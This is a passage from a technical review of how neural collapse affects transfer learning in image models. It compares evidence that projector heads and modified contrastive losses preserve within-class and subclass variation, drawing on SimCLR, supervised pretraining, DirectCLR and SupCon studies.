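The NormFace result also conflicts with earlier evidence. Kornblith and colleagues found that cosine softmax lowered linear-probe accuracy on Cars by 23.6 points, whereas NormFace raised it from 25.9% to 29.7% in *Neural Collapse by Design*. Temperature does not explain the difference, because *Neural Collapse by Design* used values of 0.1 to 0.2 on ImageNet data, above the range in which Kornblith and colleagues saw transfer get steadily worse. However, its cross-entropy baseline was much weaker, at 67.0% on Pets compared with 92.0% for Kornblith and colleagues. A weak baseline is easier to improve, so the gains might not hold for a backbone that already transfers well.

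*Neural Collapse by Design* did not test coarse-to-fine transfer, and it acknowledges that collapsed features may struggle to separate subclasses there.

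## The case that a projector head protects the features beneath it

Some researchers accept that training collapses the features the loss acts on, so they reuse features from a lower layer. They train with a projector head on top of the backbone and discard the head after pretraining. If most of the collapse happens inside the head, the backbone can keep variation that the source task does not need.

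### The projector in SimCLR

The practice began in label-free learning. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced it as part of SimCLR, a contrastive method that crops, recolours and blurs each image twice at random. A ResNet-50 backbone turns each copy into a vector h of 2,048 features, and a projector with one hidden layer turns h into a vector z of 128 numbers:

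z = W₂ ReLU(W₁ h)

A batch of N images produces 2N copies. For two copies i and j of the same image, the loss is

loss(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ], summed over all copies k ≠ i

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and τ is the temperature. This is a version of InfoNCE, a loss that became central to label-free learning, according to Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning*. It is the cross-entropy of a task in which the network has to pick out copy j from the 2N − 1 other copies. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, there is one right answer among 8,191.

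SimCLR in effect treats each image as its own class, and its loss falls when the projector's output, z, leaves out whatever differs between copies of the same image. This includes colour, which SimCLR alters at random, but someone who later wants to identify flowers may need it.

The projector makes a large difference to the quality of the backbone's features. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and fitted linear probes to the backbone. Accuracy was 51.5% without a projector, 61.1% with a single linear layer, and 66.5% with a two-layer nonlinear projector. The backbone's features can also be much better than the projector's output in the same network. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reports gaps of up to 30 percentage points on ImageNet for label-free methods.

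### What a projector allows and does not require

A small example shows how a projector could also help a classifier. Suppose each image has a class c, which is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a subclass s, which is +1 for one breed of each animal and −1 for another, equally common breed. The backbone outputs h = (c, s), and the projector keeps only the first coordinate, so its output is z = c. The classifier and the loss act on z.

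At the projector's output, all dogs have the same z, which is exact variability collapse. A probe on z can identify at most half of the images by breed. In the backbone, the variance within each class is 1, and a linear probe on h identifies all four breeds perfectly. (The pseudo-inverse version of NC1 misses this difference and is zero at both layers.)

However, a backbone that outputs h = (c, 0) has the same loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the second coordinate of h is zero, so the loss does nothing to preserve the breed. Weight decay favours the backbone that omits the breed, because computing s takes weights that are unnecessary for the source task.

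The unconstrained features model makes the difficulty more general. Fix any projector and classifier, linear or not, and let each feature vector h be a free variable with the cost

loss(projector(h), class) + (λ_H/2) ‖h‖²

This quantity is the same function of h for every image of a class, so any h that minimizes it for one image also minimizes it for the others. Collapse below the projector is therefore always among the optimal solutions in this model. This agrees with Tirer and Bruna's finding that full collapse remains optimal with a second layer.

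Any protection must come from something the model leaves out. A real backbone cannot place each image's features freely, training stops after a finite time, and weight decay may be weak. Experiments are needed to show whether these differences are enough to protect the features.

### Supervised pretraining with and without a projector

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2022) reported the main experiments on supervised pretraining in *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining*. They divided ImageNet into 652 source classes, mostly living things, and 348 target classes of human-made instruments and equipment. They pretrained a ResNet-50 on the source classes, froze it, and trained a linear classifier on the target classes. Their projector had a linear layer with 4,096 outputs, batch normalization (which rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance across the batch), a ReLU,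 and a second linear layer with 256 outputs.

They made the same comparison for two label-free methods, BYOL and MoCo. BYOL trains one network to predict another network's output for a different copy of the same image, and does not push different images apart. MoCo is a contrastive method that compares each image with a stored set of earlier ones.

| Pretraining | Epochs | Accuracy without projector (%) | Accuracy with projector (%) | Redundancy without | Redundancy with |
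|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 100 | 55.9 | 63.1 | 0.078 | 0.035 |
| Supervised | 300 | 54.4 | 64.1 | 0.087 | 0.034 |
| BYOL | 300 | 39.0 | 62.3 | 0.247 | 0.037 |
| MoCo, first version | 300 | 54.1 | 59.2 | 0.069 | 0.058 |

Redundancy is the average absolute correlation between pairs of features. It is 1 when every feature carries the same signal and nearly 0 when all are uncorrelated, so high redundancy is a sign of dimensional collapse. The projector lowered redundancy in every case.

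Many researchers blamed the labels for the weaker transfer of supervised networks. But with a projector, the supervised network scored 64.1%, higher than BYOL's 62.3%. Wang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the gap between supervised and label-free pretraining to the projector, which label-free methods usually had and supervised ones did not.

After 100 epochs, the gain in other backbones was 7.6 points for ResNet-101, 6.6 for EfficientNet-b2, 4.9 for ResNet-34 and 1.7 for Swin-tiny, a small vision transformer. *Exploring the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining with an MLP Projector* also reports, in its supplement, the same experiment with cosine softmax, the loss that transferred poorly in Kornblith and colleagues' study. The projector raised accuracy from 53.7% to 59.0%.

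### Where in the network the gain appears

Wang and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the output of each of a ResNet-50's five stages to find where transfer got worse. From the first stage to the fourth, ordinary supervised features transferred better than those of BYOL and both versions of MoCo, so labels helped the earlier layers. Between the fourth and fifth stages, accuracy on the target classes fell for the supervised network and the first version of MoCo, which both lacked a projector. It kept rising for BYOL and the second version of MoCo, which both had one.

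Adding a projector to the supervised network removed the drop. We would expect this if the layers nearest the loss specialize in the source task and the projector takes over that position.

The effect of training length also depended on the projector. Without it, accuracy on the target classes rose until about epoch 210 and then declined, while the source classes continued to separate. With it, accuracy was higher after 300 epochs than after 100. The decline occurred within a single training run, so it has the same confound as Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran's checkpoints. But accuracy did not decline in the projector network, which trained just as long, so long training alone is not enough to cause the decline.

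### The theory behind the decline

Wang and colleagues explain the decline using the discriminative ratio φ, the average squared distance between class means divided by the average variance within classes. It is roughly the inverse of the CDNV, so higher values mean more collapse. They prove that once φ on the source classes passes a threshold, increasing it further lowers φ on the target classes. The threshold is lower when the two sets of classes differ more.

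The argument starts from a target class whose images the old classifier assigns to various source classes. Let P be the probability that two images of the same target class land in the same source class. The paper then writes

spread within a target class = P × (spread within source classes) + (1 − P) × (distance between source classes)

If the spread within source classes is 1, the distance between them is 2 and P is 0.1, the target class has a spread of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9. Its images are almost as far apart as the source classes are. Moving the source classes further apart therefore also separates images that belong together in the new task.

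The intuition is reasonable, but the proof is weak. It assumes much of its conclusion, that the target classes move closer together relative to the source classes as φ rises on the source classes. It also treats an inequality between two rates of change as equivalent to an inequality between their totals, which is not true in general. The theorem offers a reason why a less collapsed backbone might transfer better, but it does not include a projector, so it does not explain why a projector makes the backbone less collapsed.

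One prediction did hold in the supplement, where Wang and colleagues split the same 1,000 classes at random so that the source and target classes resembled each other. Galanti and colleagues' theory describes this situation. From epoch 60 to epoch 240, plain supervised training did about as well as training with a projector. It was only slightly worse at epoch 300 and showed no late decline. The projector's advantage therefore depends heavily on how different the new classes are from the source classes.

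### Fewer labels and fine-tuning

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues pretrained on all of ImageNet for 300 epochs and transferred to 12 datasets, including chest X-rays, satellite images, sketches and diseased crops.

| Use of the backbone | Without projector (%) | With projector (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.9 | 81.7 |
| Five new classes, five labels each | 67.8 | 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 images | 70.5 | 71.7 |

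The projector helped in the few-label setting, where collapse should be most useful according to the previous view. Networks trained with the supervised contrastive loss gained even more, 13.7 points, on linear probes, but fine-tuning reduced the benefit to about one point. Kornblith and colleagues had found the same kind of recovery with target datasets of 2,040 images or more, and this experiment extends that finding to 1,000 images.

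The gain was also small on COCO, a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, where Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network. With 100 epochs of pretraining, the projector raised average precision, the usual score for this task, from 38.9 to 39.7.

### Which parts of the projector matter

If the projector works by absorbing the collapse, it might need many weights of its own. Wang and colleagues tested this by building the projector up from its parts while keeping its output at 2,048 dimensions.

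| Between backbone and classifier | Target accuracy (%) | φ on source classes | Redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9 | 2.03 | 0.078 |
| One linear layer | 56.6 | 1.51 | 0.067 |
| Two linear layers with ReLU | 60.1 | 1.36 | 0.065 |
| Two linear layers with batch normalization | 61.0 | 1.27 | 0.037 |
| Batch normalization and ReLU only | 60.5 | 1.05 | 0.037 |
| Complete projector | 62.5 | 1.12 | 0.035 |

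Batch normalization and a ReLU gave 4.6 of the 6.6 points, although together they have only about 4,000 trainable parameters and no weights that mix features. Most of the benefit therefore does not require a projector that can learn a separate representation.

The single linear layer added only 0.7 points here, compared with 9.6 points in Jing and colleagues' SimCLR experiment. This is probably because a classification network already has a linear classifier between its features and the loss, while SimCLR without a projector applies the loss directly to its features.

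The table also weakens the idea that within-class variance alone determines transfer. The version with only batch normalization and a ReLU had the least collapsed features (φ = 1.05) but came third in accuracy.

### The trade-off with source accuracy

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022), in *No Reason for No Supervision*, examined how much the projector reduces performance on the source task. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for 100 epochs with cosine softmax. To this setup they added multi-crop, which trains on one large and eight small crops of each image, and then projectors of different depths. They also fitted linear classifiers for 13 other datasets and averaged the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers.

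| Setup | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Transfer (average log-odds) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine softmax | 76.6 | 0.10 |
| With multi-crop | 79.7 | 0.25 |
| With multi-crop and projector, 1 hidden layer | 79.8 | 1.15 |
| With multi-crop and projector, 2 hidden layers | 78.6 | 1.31 |
| With multi-crop and projector, 3 hidden layers | 77.5 | 1.33 |

The first hidden layer improved transfer by 0.90, which is like going from 50% accuracy to 71%, without lowering ImageNet accuracy. Further layers improved transfer only a little and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.3 points. Widening the hidden layer from 512 to 8,192 units also raised transfer, from 0.82 to 1.22, and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 79.4%. Each configuration was trained only once, so small differences may be noise.

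Their best network for transfer, t-ReX, combined a three-layer projector with a loss that compares each image with running averages of the classes. It transferred better than DINO, a leading label-free method, and was more accurate on ImageNet. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that training with labels need not harm transfer.

Sariyildiz and colleagues also measured how projectors changed the features. Projectors increased the distance between ImageNet images of the same class, but on the target datasets that distance did not correlate strongly with accuracy. Accuracy was higher when fewer of an image's features were close to zero, and projectors greatly reduced their number. Projectors also spread the variance more evenly over the available directions. These results suggest that the projector helps more by preventing dimensional collapse than by preserving variance within classes,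 but they come from a comparison of only four networks.

### Two causes of dimensional collapse in contrastive learning

Contrastive learning makes it easier to study how a loss removes directions, because there is no classifier. Jing and colleagues found that some of the 128 directions in SimCLR's projector output carried almost no variance. The backbone's 2,048 features collapsed in the same way when the network was trained without a projector, but not when it was trained with one.

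They traced the collapse to two causes, using linear networks trained with InfoNCE. One is strong augmentation. In a network with a single layer, z = Wx, gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights according to

dW/dt = W X, where X = (covariance of the data) − (covariance of the augmentation)

Both covariances are weighted averages over pairs of images. If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). If different images vary by 1 along some direction but two copies of the same image vary by 2, that direction's entry in X is −1, so its weight shrinks exponentially and is below 1% of its initial size by t = 5. The loss removes this direction because it is more often misleading than helpful for matching copies.

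The other cause operates even when augmentation is weak, but it requires at least two layers. In a network z = W₂W₁x, training aligns the two matrices, and each singular value of one pairs up with a singular value of the other. If both values in a pair equal σ, they grow at the rate

dσ/dt = σ³ x

where x measures the strength of the signal in that direction. A singular value that starts at a tenth of another's size therefore grows at first only a thousandth as fast. The strong directions dominate long before the weak ones have grown, and the output has low effective rank. This does not depend on weight decay, which the analysis leaves out.

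### DirectCLR

If a linear projector passes on only a few directions, we could choose those directions in advance instead of training the projector. Jing and colleagues did this with DirectCLR, which applies InfoNCE to a fixed part of the backbone's feature vector and gives the rest no direct training signal. The whole vector is then available for new tasks. This is almost the same as the earlier toy case, where the loss acts on the first coordinate and ignores the second.

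| Head between backbone and InfoNCE | ImageNet linear probe (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| Trained, restricted to rotations | 52.2 |
| Trained, rescales each feature separately | 60.2 |
| Trained linear layer | 61.1 |
| Fixed, low rank | 62.3 |
| DirectCLR (fixed part of the features) | 62.7 |
| Trained nonlinear projector | 66.5 |

A head that could only rotate the features barely helped, so the benefit comes from the head treating directions unequally. Setting this unequal treatment in advance worked slightly better than learning it.

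Jing and colleagues argue that the features the loss does not directly touch become useful because of the skip connection in the last block of the ResNet. The gradient enters only through the chosen features, but it spreads to all the channels below as it passes back through the block's nonlinear layers. The skip connection then copies those channels forward into the full feature vector. The last block therefore acts as a nonlinear projector that is kept after training. Jing and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse, and DirectCLR still trails a model trained with such a projector by 3.8 points.

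### Reweighting and leftover features

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan et al., 2024) gives the most direct account of why the backbone keeps features that the loss does not use. It shows that training a linear backbone W₁ with a linear projector W₂ balances the two layers so that they have the same singular values. The singular values of the combined network are therefore the squares of those values. If the backbone gives one property of the image a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, the projector's output gives them weights of 0.81 and 0.01, which raises the ratio between them from 9 to 81.

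The backbone and the projector both contain the weaker property, but a probe needs fewer labelled examples to find it in the backbone. By this account, the backbone's advantage is greatest when the new task depends on a property that pretraining gives too little weight.

In a nonlinear network, the projector can drop a property completely while the backbone retains it. Xue and colleagues prove this for a simplified network that processes each property separately and sets any signal below a threshold to zero. The data have a class and an independent subclass, as in the toy case. Training on the class labels reduces the subclass signal at the projector's output. Once the subclass signal inside the projector falls below the threshold, the output and the gradient are both exactly zero, so the backbone's weight for the subclass stops changing.

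At the moment the subclass signal is blocked, the backbone's output times the projector's weight equals the threshold. Suppose the threshold started at b and has only risen, while the projector's weight started at √b or less and has only fallen. Then the backbone's output must be at least b/√b = √b. For b = 0.01, a subclass signal of at least 0.1 remains in the backbone's output.

This explains how a backbone can keep the second coordinate when the loss does not require it, but the part it keeps is left over from the random starting weights. Weight decay shrinks even that to zero in the long run. Xue and colleagues argue that this effect is negligible in practice, because a weight decay of 10⁻⁶ would reduce a weight by only about 0.01% over 100 epochs. Their calculation applies the decay once per epoch, whereas training applies it at every step, multiplied by the learning rate.

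The estimate is very different for ordinary supervised training. Sariyildiz and colleagues used a weight decay of 10⁻⁴ for about 500,000 steps, with an average learning rate of about 0.05. At these settings, weight decay would shrink a weight that received no other gradient to about 8% of its starting size. Their projectors still improved transfer greatly, so leftover signals are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Batch normalization may restore the scale of such signals, or the projector may keep using them and send gradients back.

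Xue and colleagues trained models without labels on CIFAR-10 images with MNIST digits pasted onto them. Stronger weight decay reduced the advantage of the backbone's features over the projector's output, and eventually reversed it.

### Fixed heads in place of trained ones

If unequal weighting matters most, a fixed head should also work. Xue and colleagues built one that leaves the first feature unchanged, divides the second by κ, the third by κ², and so on, for a constant κ above 1. The table compares it with a trained projector in four settings. In the digit task, pretraining used the combined images, and the probe then classified ordinary MNIST digits. UrbanCars tests whether a classifier can adapt from a few examples when groups that were rare in training become common.

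| Target task | Pretraining | No head (%) | Trained projector (%) | Fixed head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Label-free | 77.0 | 97.3 | 97.3 |
| UrbanCars | Supervised | 82.2 | 86.1 | 87.0 |
| CIFAR-100, from 20 broad classes to 100 fine ones | Supervised contrastive | 21.8 | 36.0 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR-100, from 20 broad classes to 100 fine ones | Supervised | 31.4 | 33.7 | 32.2 |

The fixed head matched or beat the trained projector on the first two tasks. In coarse-to-fine transfer, where neural collapse is the main concern, it recovered about 60% of the gain with the supervised contrastive loss and only a third with ordinary supervised training. Reweighting is therefore a good explanation for some of the benefit, but a trained projector has a further effect when the task depends on telling subclasses apart.

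The gain from the trained projector was also modest with ordinary supervised training, where fine-class accuracy rose by 2.3 points to 33.7%. A probe on the projector's output reached 29.7% on the fine classes, while probes on the backbone and the projector were equally accurate on the 20 broad classes (about 53%). The projector discarded information about the fine classes, as the view predicts, but the backbone had not kept much more.

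Other evidence shows that a head can help without being trained. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reports that, in label-free training, a projector with random, frozen weights gave better features than no projector. Researchers have also tried freezing the projector as a simplex ETF, which fixes its output to the geometry of neural collapse.

### Expansion and shrinkage

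Gui, Ma and Zhong (2023), in *Unraveling Projection Heads in Contrastive Learning*, ask why even a linear projector's output can be worse than the features that enter it. They keep the backbone fixed and train only the projector. In their model, the features of two classes lie around +μ and −μ, with variance 1 in every direction, and augmentation adds noise of variance σ².

Depending on the settings, the contrastive loss makes the projector either stretch the features along the line between the classes or compress them along it. Gui and colleagues call these expansion and shrinkage. The approximate boundary is at the temperature

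τ* = 2‖μ‖² / [(1 + σ² + ‖μ‖²) log(1 + 2σ²)]

The projector shrinks the class direction when the temperature is below a certain boundary and expands it at higher temperatures. For ‖μ‖ = 5, the boundary is about 1.7 when σ² = 1 and about 10.5 when σ² = 0.1, so weak augmentation and low temperatures both favour shrinkage.

Two parts of the loss conflict. One rewards matching the copies of an image, which is easier if the class direction dominates, because noise then changes the angle between the copies very little. The other rewards spreading different images evenly over the sphere. That is easier if no direction dominates, which means compressing the class direction, along which the classes form two clumps.

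Compressing a direction doesn't necessarily destroy information, because a probe can compensate with larger weights. Its error stays the same when there are far more labelled examples than features. With fewer examples, training tends to produce probes with small weights, which makes the compressed direction harder to use. Gui and colleagues saw this effect with a frozen ResNet-18 on STL-10 images, where raising the temperature strengthened expansion and improved accuracy on the projector's output.

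Xue and colleagues object that this analysis does not show why training with a projector improves the backbone, since the analysis keeps the backbone fixed. The objection is fair, because expansion and shrinkage explain why people should sometimes discard a projector and predict cases where they should keep it, but do not explain the difference between 55.9% and 63.1% in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

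### A narrow output

*Neural Collapse by Design* reports that removing the projector from supervised contrastive training lowered accuracy by more than 2 points on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-100 and ImageNet, though not on CIFAR-10. It suggests another reason for the projector's benefit, which is that it reduces 2,048 features to 128, close to the 99 directions that a simplex ETF of 100 classes needs.

That cannot be the general explanation. A simplex ETF of ImageNet's 1,000 classes needs 999 directions and does not fit into 128, yet the projector helped there too. Sariyildiz and colleagues found that the width of the projector's output had little effect on transfer. Wang and colleagues' projector worked almost as well with 2,048 outputs (62.5%) as with 256 (63.1%). The comparison in *Neural Collapse by Design* also measures accuracy on the training datasets, so it provides little evidence about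 new tasks.

Projectors are used in practice, but *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) still describes the theoretical understanding of them as "quite limited".

### Choosing the layer to keep

Bordes and colleagues treat discarding the projector as a special case of an older practice in transfer learning, taking features from an intermediate layer. They call removing the last layers "guillotine regularization" and distinguish it from adding a projector, because the best place to cut is not always the boundary between the backbone and the projector. On this view, a projector is similar to the tunnel that Masarczyk and colleagues found in ordinary networks, except that it is added deliberately.

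In one experiment, a network was trained to predict the rotation of computer-generated objects, and probes were attached to every layer. The last layer was best for predicting rotation. For other properties, such as the position of the light, the best layer was three to five layers earlier. The network had to discard information about the lighting to predict rotation well, and it did so gradually across its final layers.

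They found the same dependence in supervised networks with three-layer projectors. After training on 250 ImageNet classes, the projector's output was best for new images of those classes. For other ImageNet classes, the best features came from the backbone or the projector's first layer (the paper's text and figure caption differ on which). When a network was trained on all of ImageNet, the projector's second layer gave the best results on Places205 (scenes) and CLEVR (synthetic objects), so discarding the whole projector would have lowered accuracy on both.

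Bordes and colleagues tested whether a mismatch between tasks causes the problem by changing what SimCLR treats as a matching pair. Normally a pair consists of two copies of one image. When they used two images of the same ImageNet class instead, the projector's output became much better than the backbone's for classifying ImageNet, and removing the projector no longer helped on several other datasets. When they paired each image with a similar one chosen by a trained network, the gap between the projector and the backbone narrowed even without labels. This is good evidence that the benefit of discarding the projector depends on how much the pretraining task differs from the new one.

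When Bordes and colleagues varied the temperature or learning rate of three label-free methods, accuracy changed considerably on the projector's output but hardly at all on the backbone's. The projector appears to absorb the effects of a poor setting, as the protective view predicts. Collapse measured at the projector's output is therefore a poor guide to the backbone, and people who want the best features for a new task have to test several layers on labelled examples from that task.

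## The case that the training loss must keep variation within classes

A projector head leaves the loss unchanged and relies on the layers below to keep the within-class variation that the loss removes. Other researchers would change the loss. They argue that if a loss is lowest when all images of a class have the same features, training will eventually remove the differences between subclasses unless another part of the loss pushes those images apart.

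### The supervised contrastive loss

Much of this work starts from the supervised contrastive loss, or SupCon, which Khosla et al. introduced in 2020. It works like SimCLR's loss but treats all images of a class as matching, not just altered copies of one image. Jeong, Kim and Hero (2025), in *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning*, write the loss for image a as

loss(a) = −(1/|P|) Σ log [ exp(z_a·z_p/τ) / Σ exp(z_a·z_j/τ) ]

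The outer sum runs over the set P of other images with the same label as image a, and the inner sum runs over all images j in the batch other than a. Every output z has length 1, and τ is again the temperature.

A short argument shows where this loss is lowest. Let s be the average similarity z_a·z_p between image a and the rest of its class, t its average similarity to the set N of images from other classes. The exponential is convex, so replacing individual similarities with their averages can only lower the inner sum. Therefore

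loss(a) ≥ log( |P| + |N| exp(−(s − t)/τ) )

The bound falls as the gap s − t grows. For K classes of equal size, the average gap is largest when all images of a class map to one point, so that s = 1, and the K points form a simplex ETF, so that t = −1/(K − 1). The loss then equals the bound, so class collapse is the optimum, as Graf et al. proved in 2021.

For example, suppose the classes are dogs and cats, each with two equally common breeds. The table gives the loss at τ = 0.5 for a large batch, after subtracting the logarithm of the batch size.

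| Arrangement of the four breeds | Loss |
|---|---|
| All dogs at one point, all cats at the opposite point | −0.675 |
| The two breeds of each animal 20° apart | −0.671 |
| The four breeds at the corners of a square | −0.132 |

Moving beagles away from poodles makes half of the matching pairs less similar, which raises the loss. It also shrinks the inner sum, which lowers the loss by a smaller amount. At 20° the net increase is only 0.004, so the pressure to merge the breeds is weak there, but nothing else in the loss offsets it.

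### Adding a contrastive term within each class

In *Perfectly Balanced*, Chen and colleagues add a term that does oppose it. Their loss is (1 − α) times a version of SupCon plus α times

−log [ exp(z_a·z_a′/τ) / Σ exp(z_a·z_p/τ) ], summed over images p of the same class

where a′ is an altered copy of image a. This is the InfoNCE loss restricted to one class, so it penalizes a dog for resembling other dogs.

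The two terms have incompatible optima. SupCon alone favours class collapse, while the new term alone favours spreading each class evenly over the whole sphere, which mixes dogs with cats. To find out whether a compromise exists, Chen and colleagues studied two classes in which half the images of each class lie at an angle θ to one side of the class centre and half at θ to the other side. The best angle satisfies

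sin²θ = (τ/2) log[ (3α − 1)/(3 − 3α) ]

The logarithm is positive only when α is greater than 2/3. At α = 0.7 and τ = 0.5, θ is about 13°, so the two breeds of dog would be 26° apart. Chen and colleagues prove that this arrangement gives a lower loss than both collapse and complete mixing for a range of α starting at 2/3.

That range is probably very narrow in practice. With many dimensions, random points on a sphere are nearly at right angles to each other. The loss is then about −α/τ for complete mixing and −2(1 − α)/τ for collapse, and these are equal at α = 2/3. Mixing therefore becomes optimal almost as soon as collapse stops being optimal. Measurements on CIFAR-10 are consistent with this. The features were collapsed at low α, spread out over a small range of α, and mixed at high α.

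### Why spread alone is not enough

Even the right amount of spread within a class does not guarantee that the features group beagles together. Suppose a network sends a random half of the dogs to one point and the other half to a second point. The loss is the same as if the dogs were split by breed, but the features carry no information about breed. Chen and colleagues prove that swapping dogs between the points in this way leaves their loss unchanged when the network can map images to features arbitrarily.

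Something else has to keep similar images together, and data augmentation can do this. If a network gives altered copies of an image the same features and responds smoothly to the alterations, it tends to give similar images similar features. On CIFAR-10, removing augmentation from the within-class term lowered accuracy on subclasses from 77.1% to 41.7%.

Chen and colleagues also derive an error bound for coarse-to-fine transfer. The bound grows with the ratio of images' average distance from their subclass centre to their average distance from their class centre. It is therefore low when images spread widely within a class but cluster tightly within each subclass. The largest value they measured for this ratio was 1.94 with SupCon and 1.05 with the added term.

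### Results on subclasses

Chen and colleagues trained small vision transformers on broad labels and fitted linear probes to predict the fine labels. They added a cross-entropy classifier to every model. Their full method also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and gives its features to the probe along with the other features.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10, 2 to 10 classes (%) | CIFAR-100, 20 to 100 (%) | TinyImageNet, 67 to 200 (%) | Average of five tests (%) |
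|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 71.1 | 54.2 | 44.4 | 65.0 |
| SupCon | 51.8 | 56.1 | 43.9 | 59.4 |
| SupCon with within-class term | 77.1 | 58.7 | 45.8 | 66.7 |
| Ordinary InfoNCE | 77.6 | 60.5 | 44.9 | 67.6 |
| Full method with autoencoder | 79.1 | 65.0 | 49.6 | 70.5 |

The within-class term raised the average by 7.3 points over SupCon, and the full method raised it by 11.1. Most of the 7.3-point gain came from CIFAR-10, where accuracy rose by 25.3 points, compared with 2.6 on CIFAR-100. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of broad classes, because the two in CIFAR-10 collapse more easily than the 20 in CIFAR-100.

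However, SupCon is a weak baseline here. The within-class term beat plain cross-entropy by only 1.8 points on average and did slightly worse than ordinary InfoNCE, which uses no labels. The autoencoder's features alone, trained with cross-entropy, averaged 67.8%. Much of the full method's success therefore comes from a second network rather than from a better contrastive loss. On photographs of 200 bird species, the within-class term did not help (7.5%, against 7.8% for SupCon).

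Compared with SupCon, the term raised accuracy on the source task of classifying the broad classes, from 96.5% to 98.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.2% to 78.3% on CIFAR-100. The probe used the same features as the contrastive loss, so there was no discarded projector to shield them from the loss's effects.

### The loss and the optimizer

The theory so far concerns training images. In *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023) asked whether minimizing a supervised contrastive loss also merges subclasses in new images. They analysed a linear network with the spectral contrastive loss, a simpler variant that replaces the logarithm with squared similarities.

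Every minimizer of this loss gives all training images of a class the same features. But some minimizers still separate the subclasses of new images almost perfectly. For example, suppose each training image contains a breed signal of +1 or −1 and a noise pattern of size 1 that no other image shares. One output of the network could be the breed signal minus a correction triggered by each image's own noise pattern. The output is zero for every training image, as collapse requires. A new image has a different noise pattern, so no correction applies and the output reveals its breed.

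Such a network needs a separate correction for every training example. With 5,000 examples, this output adds 5,001 to the sum of squared weights, but a network that ignores breed reaches the same loss without this output. Xue and colleagues prove that, among the networks that minimize the loss, the one with the smallest weights ignores the subclass entirely if the subclass signal averages zero, and almost entirely if it doesn't.

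In Xue and colleagues' model, gradient descent first strengthens the dominant direction among the class centres. A subclass property such as fluffiness contributes to that direction if its average over all images is large enough, and they prove that the network then learns it early. In simulations, the network later unlearned it.

A ResNet-18 trained with SupCon on the 20 broad classes of CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Probe accuracy on the 100 fine classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell. Accuracy on the broad classes did not drop, so ordinary overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the decline. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern with cross-entropy, though many subclasses stayed separable to the end of training.

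The loss determines what happens to the training images, but it has many minimizers, and what happens to new images depends on which one the optimizer leads the network towards. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent unlearns subclasses because it tends to find simple solutions, but they do not prove that it reaches the minimizer with the smallest weights. If the conjecture is right, stopping early could preserve subclasses without any change to the loss. The alternative minimizers are not a practical remedy, because they depend on memorizing noise.

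Changing the loss removes the conflict between simplicity and keeping subclasses. Xue and colleagues add a label-free contrastive term that is lower when the network separates individual images, so discarding breed information raises the loss. They prove that the minimizer of the combined loss with the smallest norm can keep both class and subclass. But the label-free term fills the available dimensions with whatever varies most, so a strong background signal can still crowd out a weak subclass signal.

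On CIFAR-100, the combined loss raised fine-class accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%. Xue and colleagues measured its effect on the source task using a version of the dataset with an irrelevant random signal added to each image. On this version, broad-class accuracy rose from 61.1% to 63.9% and fine-class accuracy from 28.1% to 35.7%. They do not mention a projector in their training setup.

### Conditions on loss weight and temperature

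In *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Lee, Oh and colleagues (2025) work out how much weight the label-free term needs to prevent class collapse. Their loss is (1 − α) times SupCon plus α times a label-free contrastive loss. They treat the outputs as unit vectors that can be optimized directly, as in the unconstrained features model, and assume K classes, n images per class and at least Kn − 1 dimensions.

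They prove that the optimum always belongs to a single family of arrangements. At one end, each class is a point and the points form a simplex ETF. At the other end, all Kn images form a simplex ETF of their own, with no trace of the classes. Classes keep some variance if and only if

α > (Kn − 1 + E) / (n(K − 1 + E)), where E = exp( K/((K − 1)τ) )

With ten classes and many images per class, α must exceed 0.549 at τ = 0.5 and 0.804 at τ = 0.9. At the common setting of τ = 0.1, with 200 images per class, an α of 0.005 is enough. A low temperature makes the label-free term more effective because it increases the penalty on the most similar pairs.

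The condition only rules out exact collapse. For the amount of variance at low temperatures, their equations simplify to approximately

variance within classes ≈ τ (1 − 1/n) log[ α(n − 1)/(1 − α) ]

when α is above the threshold and not too close to 1. Since the outputs have length 1, the total variance cannot exceed 1. For α = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives 0.20, 0.38 and about 0.53 for 10, 50 and 200 images per class. In actual training, n is the number of images per class in a batch, so batch size affects collapse too.

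Lee and colleagues tested the theory with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using those three values of n and many values of α and τ. The measured variance closely followed the exact predictions, even though the output had only 128 dimensions, far fewer than the theory assumes.

They also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, and fitted linear probes for 11 datasets.

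| Weight α of the label-free term | Variance within classes | Average transfer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014 | 68.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.021 | 68.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.078 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.133 | 69.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.192 | 68.7 |
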